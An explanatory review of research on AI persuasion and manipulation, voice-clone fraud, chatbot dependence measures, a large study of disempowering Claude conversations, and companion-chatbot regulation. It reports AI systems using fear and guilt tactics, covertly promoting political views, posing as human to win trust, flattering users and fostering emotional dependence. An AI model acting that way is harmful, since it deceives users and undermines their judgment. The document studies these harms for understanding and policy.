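How often the model used manipulative tactics poorly predicted how well it influenced people. A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight such tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the first model was told to manipulate people and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the share of people swayed in the policy conversations did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Some tactics were correlated with more belief change and others, including appeals to fear and guilt, with less. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference. For example, the model may have pushed harder when someone resisted.

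A company could therefore misjudge how many people its model would sway if it only counted manipulative replies, and it would miss failed attempts at manipulation if it only measured whether people changed their minds. Testing in one country isn't enough either, since results from India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The comparison with cards shows that talking to an AI can influence people more than reading a few arguments can, but not that AI manipulates better than a person would. To test that, researchers could give human and AI persuaders the same hidden goal, then tell participants how the persuader had tried to influence them and ask whether they stood by their decisions. If more people regretted what the AI had talked them into, that would be good evidence that the AI manipulated more effectively.

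### Correcting false beliefs

AI can talk people out of false beliefs as well as into them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who changed their minds after such conversations mostly credited the AI's facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. People can be wrong about what persuaded them, but their accounts match the finding that AI persuades mainly through the information it provides.

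In the quiz experiment, people's accuracy rose by 12.2 points when Claude argued for the right answer, nearly as much as it fell when Claude argued for the wrong one. A person who gives up a false belief about a vaccine after talking to a chatbot is less vulnerable than before. But a chatbot arguing the opposite might persuade the same person just as easily, so the effect depends a lot on who instructs the chatbot and whether its facts are right.

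### Do the shifts last?

Much of the effect wears off within months. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the contest with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. When the researchers offered people another chance to donate about four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

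*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that a reflective conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and that the effect had not shrunk 14 days later. Two weeks is too short to show that it would last longer than the political effects.

Short-lived effects can still do lasting harm, because a fraud victim only has to believe the fraudster until the money is gone. For political views, researchers would need to know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. They could randomly assign people to have either one conversation or one a month, then measure their views and actions several times over the next year. Going by the precision of the 2026 follow-up, they would need roughly 12,000 people to detect a lasting shift of one point.

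### Persuasion in ordinary use

Experiments pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot, which most people rarely do otherwise. Velez and colleagues instead had 3,160 American voters use a specially built assistant for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers had it quietly argue against some randomly chosen participants' views on a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of this shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from a single openly persuasive conversation. In a vote on the policy, the quiet approach would have moved about 1% of votes and the open one about 21%.

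The quiet approach gave the assistant few chances to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics, 40% of the people in that group never saw basic income mentioned. But this explains only part of the gap, because among people who received at least one argument about it, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in open conversations.

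People who had the persuasive assistant were also slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it. This is good evidence for the sceptics about politics. It is weaker evidence about shopping or money, because someone who asks a chatbot which pension to choose gives it a chance to persuade them that this assistant usually lacked. A company could also train a model to be persuasive instead of just changing its instructions.

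### Cloned voices, synthetic faces and long frauds

A fraudster may not need a good argument if an AI voice clone convinces the victim that a relative is calling. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker in about 80% of cases. They recognised AI-generated voices as fake in only about 60%.

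People's accuracy at detecting cloned voices varies widely between studies. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many studies found accuracy between 60% and 80%, but that in one, people recognised a clone of a professor they knew as fake only 37% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people who listened to 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls did worse than chance. They often mistook real voices for fake ones, so suspicion alone didn't help. However, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners did not, overall, judge clones to be human more often than real voices.

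Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) report in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* that people often find synthetic faces more realistic than real ones, though people with exceptional face recognition were better than others at spotting them. Knowing a face may not be enough to spot a synthetic version, since *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that people could not tell synthetic pictures of familiar faces from photographs.

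Training people to detect fake voices has had mixed results. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief practice changed how listeners' brains responded to fake voices but didn't make them any better at identifying the fakes. It is safer to check a caller's identity in a way that doesn't depend on the voice. For example, a grandmother who can't recognise a cloned voice can still hang up and call her grandson on the number she already has.

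Other frauds depend on weeks of friendly messages. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people exchanged messages with two strangers for a week. They thought both were human, but one was an AI system. They trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages. On the last day, both strangers asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four).

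This is weak evidence that AI would outdo professional fraudsters. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, the two partners recommended different apps, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. But it shows that an AI can pass for human and win people's trust over a week. Criminals already use the technology. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards described using ChatGPT in their daily work. They said forced labour was still cheaper than full automation. If that changes, gangs could approach many more people, and losses could rise even if AI were no more convincing than the workers it replaced.

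### How confiding adds to exposure

Fraudsters collect personal details early on to decide whom to pursue. According to Gressel and colleagues, they look for people who have money and seem lonely or trusting. Someone who confides in a chatbot may volunteer much of this information.

Anyone who read the bereaved accountant's conversations, by getting into her account or tampering with her assistant, would learn that she lives alone and has until Friday to decide whether to sell her house. They would know whom to target and when to call. She also brings up the subjects on which someone could mislead her, such as the sale, whereas the assistant that quietly promoted views on basic income had to wait for an opening.

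The tiny effect of personal data in the political experiments is therefore only partly reassuring. It suggests that tailoring an argument to someone adds little, but knowing who is lonely or in a hurry could still be useful. Those experiments also used people's political opinions and basic facts about them, not their debts or griefs. To measure the added risk, researchers could ask new chatbot users for permission to record how much they confide, then check whether those who confide more later lose more to fraud than similar people who confide less.

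### Showing people the tactics

Telling people how a chatbot is trying to influence them may protect them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 American adults seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal, such as encouraging risky decisions when someone asked about managing money. After the AI's third reply, about half the participants saw a warning that the AI could be manipulative. From then on, those participants also saw labels on manipulative replies, and could open each label to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

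People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the AI's goal without these disclosures, and 3.3 points with them. Everyone talked to the same AI and the researchers assigned the disclosures at random, so the result supports the design view's claim that changing a product can make the same people safer. However, some participants may have reported less change because they didn't want to look gullible after the warning.

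Awareness did not always lead to resistance. About 40% of the messages from people who saw the disclosures showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the AI's motives. The disclosures lowered people's opinion of the AI's ethics more than their intention to follow its advice.

Such labels are hard to use mainly because the tactics are hard to detect. In the experiment, the labels came from the AI's own plan, which a real manipulator would hide. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all.

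Even a much better detector could raise many false alarms. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative, and that a detector labels 80% of those and 10% of the honest ones as manipulative. Out of 1,000 replies, it would correctly label eight and wrongly label 99, so about twelve in thirteen labels would be wrong. People might then ignore the labels or reject good advice. The experiment couldn't test this, because nobody in it talked to an honest AI. A follow-up could randomly assign people to an honest or a manipulative chatbot, with or without labels from a detector that sometimes makes mistakes. The labels would be worth having if they protected people from the manipulative chatbot without making them reject the honest one's advice.

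## How common is the harm, and how well can it be measured?

False alarms would also mislead researchers who use automatic detectors to count harm. Nobody has a reliable count of the people AI has harmed. Researchers have instead asked users about their habits, recorded how they work, searched their conversations with chatbots and polled experts.

Sceptics expect better methods to find less harm, while people who worry about lost abilities expect better methods to find more, because people rarely notice their own skills fading. If certain groups are especially at risk, harmful conversations should be concentrated among users who were already struggling. Such conversations should be more common with some models than others if design is to blame.

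| Method | What researchers observe | What they can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What people report about their habits and feelings | Changes people haven't noticed or won't admit |
| Recording of computer work | How much of a task a person hands over to AI | Whether the person could still do it alone |
| Expert survey | Informed opinions about who is at risk | How often harm happens |
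| Search of chat logs | What users and chatbots wrote | What users did and felt afterwards |

Tests of appropriate reliance and tests with simulated users are experiments, so they can't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

Computer scientists have mostly measured AI systems rather than the people using them. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures of how well AI systems live up to principles such as fairness and privacy. Of these, 57% assessed the model and only 25% assessed how users interact with its output (some measures covered more than one part of a system). Many came without guidance on what score should cause concern. The review's main search ended in August 2023, so it missed most research on chatbots.

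### What dependence questionnaires measure

In the LLM-D12 questionnaire, people rate 12 statements about the chatbot they use most, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"). Six statements are about relying on the chatbot for tasks and decisions, such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". The other six are about treating it as company, such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion".

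Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, tested a translation on 386 adults in Spain. People's answers fell into the two expected groups, as they had in English and Arabic. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related statements, was about 0.85 out of a possible 1 for each group. People who scored higher for dependency also scored higher for internet addiction and trusted their chatbot more.

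None of this shows that high scorers have been harmed, since people can also answer consistently about something harmless. Tran and colleagues accept that dependency, as they define it, need not be a problem. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) lists the statement "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making", which a contented and capable person could agree with. Another, "It helps me feel less alone, reducing the need to talk to others", could describe either comfort or withdrawal from friends. The Spanish scores can't show how common dependence is either, because the study included only people who used a chatbot almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one.

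The Generative AI Dependency Scale comes closer to measuring harm. Its 11 items cover preoccupation with AI, discomfort when access is limited, and bad consequences for a person's social life, studies or work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Dependency* describes the six studies, led by Goh, that developed the scale with 1,333 people in the United States and Singapore. In these studies, people with higher scores were lonelier, procrastinated more and performed worse on tasks. But part of this link comes from the scale itself, because counting bad consequences will tend to give higher scores to people whose lives are going badly. Lonely people and procrastinators may also turn to AI more.

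A third questionnaire, the AIDep-22, has 22 items on emotional, functional and cognitive dependence and on loss of control. Wu, Ni and colleagues developed it for students, using two samples of 400 (*Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, 2026). They identified frequent users as a higher-risk group. That could mean that frequent use leads to dependence, or that the questionnaire partly measures how often people use AI.

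So these questionnaires only partly separate heavy use from harm. Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026), in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, tested a newer five-item questionnaire on 5,855 people. It aims to measure emotional dependence separately from practical use and time spent, but it still relies on people's own accounts.

### People who call themselves dependent

Questionnaires may also miss people who think they have a problem. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent on AI still mostly disagreed with the statements in existing dependence scales. For example, their typical answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 out of 4.

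They used chatbots more often than the others (typically several times a day, compared with several times a week), but their sessions did not clearly differ in length. A rule that triggers a warning after an hour of continuous chat could therefore miss many of them.

The mismatch has two possible explanations. Existing scales are based on research on addiction and emotional attachment, so they may not capture practical dependence. For example, one participant couldn't start a project without first discussing it with AI, and a programmer had noticed their coding skills fading. Alternatively, young people may use "dependent" loosely, to mean that they use something a lot. Another participant felt dependent because they regularly used AI for quick information, writing and planning, which could be true of many people who would cope well without it. Testing all 290 participants without AI would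 have helped to show which explanation is right.

Such tests are important because people judge their own abilities poorly. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that compared how well people thought they understood AI with their test scores. The correlation was 0.055, close to zero, although all three studies came from one research programme. Knowing about AI is different from being dependent on it, but the result is a reason to doubt people who say they could manage without it. Similarly, people who said they often checked AI's work were no better at noticing when it misled them.

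### Counting the steps people hand over

Researchers can avoid self-reports by watching people work. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) recorded developers' keystrokes, clicks and screens, and used software to divide the recordings into steps. The language model GPT-5.2 then picked out the steps in which AI had helped and estimated how many steps an average person would have needed to do the same thing without it. If the work took *n* steps and would have taken an estimated *m* steps without AI, the score is (*m* − *n*) / *m*.

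Suppose a developer builds a web page in 20 steps and uses AI in four of them. If each of those four would have taken five steps by hand, the whole job would have taken 16 + 20 = 36 steps. AI saved 16 of those 36 steps, so the score is 16/36, or 0.44.

The researchers tested the score on 40 freelance developers, who had either one hour or four hours for a programming task. Earlier research found that people rely on tools more when they are short of time, so a good measure of reliance should be higher in the one-hour group. The average score was 0.45 in the one-hour group and 0.31 in the four-hour group. The share of code that came from AI was also higher in the one-hour group (15% compared with 5%), but that difference could more easily be due to chance. Developers' ratings of their mental effort hardly differed between the groups.

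A high score doesn't show that the developer has lost anything. When the developers later answered ten questions about how their own programs worked, those with higher scores did slightly worse, but the correlation was only −0.145. In a group of 40, that is compatible with no relationship. The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out a cluster of heavy AI users who understood their code well. Leaving out people who don't fit a pattern always makes it look stronger, so −0.145 is the better guide. Some of the developers in that cluster had used AI to build features they didn't know how to build, and seem to have learned from it.

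Ul Alam (2026) makes a similar point in *PAUSE* about a self-check for AI users, where a high result means that someone hands over a lot of thinking, not that their thinking has got worse. The Offloading Score also compares everyone with the same average person, so it measures how much they rely on AI but not whether they depend on it. Two developers who worked in the same way would get the same score, even if only one of them could have done the job alone.

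### What experts think

Experts can consider harms that nobody has measured yet. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds and read each other's reasoning between rounds. In late 2025, their 272 experts rated how vulnerable seven kinds of people and organisations were to 24 risks from AI, on a scale from 1 to 5.

For nearly all the risks, the experts' median vulnerability rating was 4 or 5 for both AI users and "affected stakeholders", people whom AI affects whether or not they use it. Developers typically got 3 or 4, and companies that supply computing power and data got 2. The experts agreed much more about who was extremely vulnerable than about who was moderately vulnerable.

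These ratings provide little evidence about whether using AI makes people vulnerable. Many of the risks, such as cyberattacks and the concentration of power, threaten even people who have never used AI. The experts also rated "users" as a single category, so the results can't show whether children or people with mental illness are at greater risk than others.

Their ratings of overreliance and unsafe use are more relevant, but hard to interpret. This risk came eighth of 24 when all the experts chose the three that worried them most, but only 20th when experts on each risk rated its severity. The lower ranking could mean that the risk is less severe than most, but it could also reflect the scale, whose highest level meant something like a million deaths or losses of 100 billion dollars. A harm made up of many small losses, such as millions of people getting slightly worse at checking facts,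 may rank low on such a scale even if the total harm is large.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, is the largest attempt to count harmful conversations. The researchers examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for "situational disempowerment". A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

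The researchers give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might falsely convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into putting economic growth first when they care more about wildlife. Or it might write a public comment for them that doesn't reflect what they think. The study doesn't count the loss of a skill unless the loss affects what someone believes, prioritizes or does, so it is a poor test of the view that AI weakens abilities.

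The researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, in three forms:

| Form of potential | What happens in the conversation | Severe example |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs | It confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | The user trusts only the chatbot's view of right and wrong |
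| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that should express their values | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

They also looked for four "amplifying factors", which might make harm more likely but are not harms themselves. These were treating the chatbot as an authority, being attached to it, depending on it to get through the day, and being vulnerable because of something like a crisis or isolation.

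To protect users' privacy, language models summarized the conversations for the researchers. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for every form and factor.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential for the other two forms was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed severe user vulnerability.

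The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk for someone who mainly asks a chatbot about their marriage.

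Chatbots contributed to false beliefs more often by agreeing too readily with what users already thought, especially about what other people were thinking or feeling, than by inventing things, which was rare. When users delegated actions to a chatbot, it often wrote complete messages for them to send to partners or relatives. Users usually asked for this help and seldom pushed back.

All four amplifying factors were associated with higher rates of potential disempowerment, as expected if certain groups are at risk. But the same model rated both the factors and the potential disempowerment from the same text, so it may have given alarming conversations high ratings for everything.

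The evidence on design is also unclear. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025. The researchers do not attribute the rise to the new models, because it was gradual and the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed.

Flagged conversations still got higher ratings when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but users gave a thumbs-up much less often than average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. A company that relied on ratings might therefore notice the advice people regret but miss the false beliefs they are happy with. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much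 change how common disempowering replies were on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite them.

### Potential harm and actual harm

The 0.076% figure is the share of conversations that could have severely distorted someone's beliefs, whether or not they did. A doctor's relationship with a patient also has the potential for disempowerment, because the doctor knows more, controls the prescriptions, and could easily mislead the patient. But a good doctor leaves the patient better informed.

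The researchers looked for actual disempowerment in conversations with at least moderate potential for it. They counted signs such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgments. Some users had sent a partner a message written by a chatbot and later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

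The true rates could be higher or lower than these figures. The researchers consider the figures a lower bound because many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice never go back and tell it. The method surely does miss cases, but the researchers checked the ratings of actual harm against only a handful of examples, and any false positives would push the figures up.

It can also be impossible to tell from a conversation whether a belief is false. If a woman writes that her former partner is following her and the chatbot agrees, a model reading the conversation can't check whether he is.

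### How many of the flags are false?

As with labels for manipulative replies, false flags could outnumber correct ones. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 (0.076%) with severe reality distortion potential. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations, or one in 2,000, then about 50,000 of those 76,000, or two-thirds, would be false flags.

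| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False flags a day | Real cases among the 76,000 flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 66,000 | 13% |
| 0.05% | 50,000 | 26,000 | 66% |
| 0.07% | 70,000 | 6,000 | 92% |

The study can't show which row is closest to the truth. To check the classifier, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven forms and factors. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of those 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. That is good enough for comparing subjects or spotting broad patterns. But 50 conversations are far too few to detect an error that occurs once in 2,000, and the researchers deliberately included extra severe cases.

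An error rate of 0.05% could also arise more easily than it sounds. Only about 7% of the conversations got past the small model, so Claude Opus 4.5 would produce that rate by being wrong about just 0.7% of those it rated. Rating a moderate case as severe would count as such an error, and the classifier was often off by one level.

Missed cases, by contrast, make the estimate too low. If 26,000 of the flags were real cases but the classifier caught only 80% of all cases, the true total would be 32,500. In a separate test, the small model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe for at least one form or factor.

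The researchers could estimate what share of the flags were false by reading a random sample of flagged conversations that users had agreed to share. A sample of 300 would make the estimate accurate to within about five percentage points.

The 8% figure for conversations about relationships is less sensitive to this problem, because flags are much more common there. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless conversations, only about 12% of the flags would be false. But most of those flags presumably mark moderate potential, as when a user asks the chatbot whether they are a good person, so the figures for the worst conversations are the least certain.

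### What a single conversation can't show

The researchers rated each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell how many people were affected. Even if all the flags were correct, 76,000 conversations a day could mean 76,000 people with one each or 7,600 people with ten each. If the risk were the same for everyone, a person who had ten conversations a week would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one severe one in a year. If the risk is concentrated in a few people, most users will never have a severe conversation, while some may have hundreds.

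How the cases are spread across users matters for the dispute between the four views. Cases spread across many people would suggest that the design affects nearly everyone, while a few people with many cases each would fit the view that certain groups are at risk. A company could check by counting flags per account, without anyone reading the conversations.

Slow changes are also hard to see in one conversation. If someone asks a chatbot to write a difficult message to her brother, a reader often can't tell whether she does this once a year or every day, or whether she could still write one herself. The conversation doesn't show what she would have done without AI, either. She might have written a better message, asked a friend who gave worse advice, or never contacted her brother.

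The results also come from one week of conversations with one company's chatbot, and other chatbots attract different users. About 62% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is no longer the newest model. The researchers published their classifier instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis.

### Measures that check each other

Researchers would learn more from chat logs, questionnaires and tests if they used all three on the same people. They could recruit 10,000 chatbot users who agree to share all their conversations for a year. Every three months, participants would complete a short task without AI and answer separate questions about how much they use it, whether they have tried and failed to cut down, and whether it has harmed their work or relationships. A friend or relative could answer some of the same questions.

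Interviewers would then talk to everyone with a flagged conversation and to a random sample of the rest, without knowing which group each person came from. Suppose the classifier flags 200 people, and the interviews find that 60 of them were harmed. The interviewers also talk to 400 of the other 9,800 people and find four who were harmed. That rate of 1% implies about 98 harmed people among the 9,800. The classifier would have wrongly flagged 140 people and missed more than 60% of those who were harmed. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, so a real study would need more interviews.

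Interviews can't show whether AI caused the harm. To test that, researchers could randomly assign some participants to take a break from AI, as in the deactivation experiment, or ask a company to give randomly chosen users a different version of its chatbot.

If the sceptics are right, the interviews should find little serious harm, and people who take a break should do no better than those who don't. If relying on AI weakens abilities, heavy users should get worse at the tasks without AI even when their questionnaires and conversations show no problems, and a long enough break should help at least some of them recover. If certain groups are at risk, most of the people harmed should have been struggling before the study began. If a chatbot's design creates the risk, harm should differ between people randomly given different versions of it.

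## Who should protect people: users, companies or the law?

Governments and companies have started to protect chatbot users although there is no reliable count of the people harmed. People favour special protection for at-risk groups, limits on design for everyone, regular practice without AI, or information and free choice, depending on which of the four views they hold.

In *Who is vulnerable to deceptive design patterns?*, Rossi, Carli and colleagues find the same link between views of who is vulnerable and proposed remedies in EU rules on manipulative websites. People who think everyone shares the same mental biases tend to propose disclosures, education and extra steps that slow users down. Regulators who focus on children and older people tend to ask for simpler explanations. Rossi and colleagues find both approaches too narrow, and neither helps against tricks that users can't see.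 People also make too many decisions online to reflect on each one, and extra information can lead them to read less.

### The EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans harmful manipulation of anyone, and Article 5(1)(b) bans harmful exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for a narrow reading of both bans.

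Suppose a 45-year-old engineer with a good salary and no disability lives alone after a divorce. His companion chatbot tells him it missed him, acts hurt when he logs off and hints that his friends don't understand him. After a year he has stopped seeing his friends, sleeps badly and panics when the app is down.

| What an authority must establish | Manipulation, 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, 5(1)(b) | The engineer |
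|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system in circulation | Someone markets it, puts it into service or uses it | The same | Met |
| A forbidden method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Probably met for (a), not for (b) |
| Distorted behaviour | The aim or effect is to impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially | Arguable |
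| Significant harm | It has happened or is reasonably likely | The same | Uncertain |

An authority must establish all four elements and a plausible causal link between them. The case under Article 5(1)(b) fails on the second element. The Commission explicitly excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it, but accepts that temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count. If the engineer lost his job and the app exploited his money worries, the ban might protect him. A long-term mental illness could also count as a disability, so the ban might start to protect him only once he had become seriously ill.

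Article 5(1)(a) is more promising, because the manipulative techniques it covers include those that exploit any kind of psychological weakness. The company doesn't have to have intended the manipulation. The Commission accepts that a system can learn it from training data or from human feedback, the process that worries supporters of the design view. The article can still apply if the engineer knows what the app is doing but can't resist it. But the company has a defence if the behaviour was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

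The authority would then have to identify a decision the app distorted, such as dropping his friends or renewing an expensive subscription. It would normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would respond, but it can look at one individual when the manipulation is personalised.

Harm is the hardest element to establish. One of the Commission's examples of significant harm is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which can lead to suicidal behaviour. The ban does not cover an app whose human-like manner makes users more engaged but causes no unhealthy dependency or other serious harm. The engineer's case is between these two. Lasting harm counts for more than brief harm, and small effects can accumulate, so a year of lost friendships and poor sleep might be enough, though the company would reply that the divorce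 caused both. The mild extra sadness that warm chatbots caused in the UK experiment would be far too little. Article 5(1)(a) therefore probably protects adults like him only in the worst cases.

### Companion chatbot laws in December 2026

Writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) found that very few countries had proposed laws on AI companions and that the EU had no specific framework for them. Since then, China's rules have taken effect and the European Commission has made two proposals.

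| Rule | Status | What it offers the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force, with company reports due from July 2027 | A referral to a crisis service if he expresses suicidal thoughts |
| China's measures on humanlike AI | In force since 15 July 2026 | A provider that must detect distress and limit excessive use |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed on 17 September 2026 | Nothing directly, because its chatbot rules protect minors |
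| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026 | A ban on manipulative interfaces and an off switch for addictive features |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, which could include a general-purpose chatbot. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must publish and follow a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

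The law does little about dependence. An earlier version would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required independent audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the final text does neither. The remaining measures may not prevent it. Flattery can sway people even when they think an AI wrote it, and a reminder after three hours would not reach people who use a chatbot often but briefly.

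Five Chinese government bodies issued rules for AI companion and emotional interaction services on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026). Providers must detect emotional distress, step in during crises, limit excessive use and give users control over their data, Xinhua (2026) reported on the day the rules took effect. Providers may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026).

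Xin (2026) compared a draft of the Chinese rules with the laws of California and New York. In Xin's view, the American laws let users decide how close to get to a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable within the relationship and actively regulates it. The engineer would get more protection in China but less privacy, because a provider can't detect his distress without monitoring his conversations. Dong and Wang (2026), writing in a Chinese law journal, still think the Chinese rules use too simple a criterion to classify vulnerable groups and should also consider people's mental state.

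The Californian and Chinese rules do little about lost skills. Neither would require a hospital, for example, to make sure its nurses keep practising theirs. California's SB 243 exempts bots used only for purposes such as productivity or technical assistance, and China's rules exclude workplace assistants and education platforms, according to CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction*.

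### The two European proposals

The KIDS Act comes closest to explicitly regulating dependence. Under the proposal, companions and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that a provider would have to predict when attachment will become dependency, and that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The proposal also doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, although training can make a chatbot agreeable and humanlike.

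By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. There is a reasonable case for this limit, since memory helps a chatbot seem like a friend, and a chatbot that has begun to affirm a delusion tends to stay consistent with its earlier messages. But as Roeingh notes, a chatbot that forgets a child's suicidal thoughts may miss vital context the next day. A provider also needs some record over time to notice a child becoming dependent on the chatbot.

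The Digital Fairness Act would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices that singled out people with an "infirmity" or unusual "credulity". Its new test would also cover a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The bereaved accountant could probably rely on that if her chatbot steered her towards an estate agent who paid for the referral. It is less clear whether the engineer's loneliness would be grave enough. He might have a stronger case under a separate ban on interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, which wouldn't require him to belong to a group or to have suffered significant harm. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

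The proposal is also one of the first two EU texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). It would let users turn off addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Shortly before publication, Cailian Press (2026) reported that a leaked draft covered AI systems that prolong use by simulating relationships, as the engineer's app does.

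An off switch suits the sceptics because it leaves the choice to the user. But someone who panics when the app is down is unlikely to switch off the features that keep him attached to it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the proposal but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. Keeping such features off until the user turns them on would protect more people and still allow a choice.

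The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That figure covers everything from subscriptions to video games, so it doesn't show how much the rules would help chatbot users. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after becoming law.

### What companies have promised

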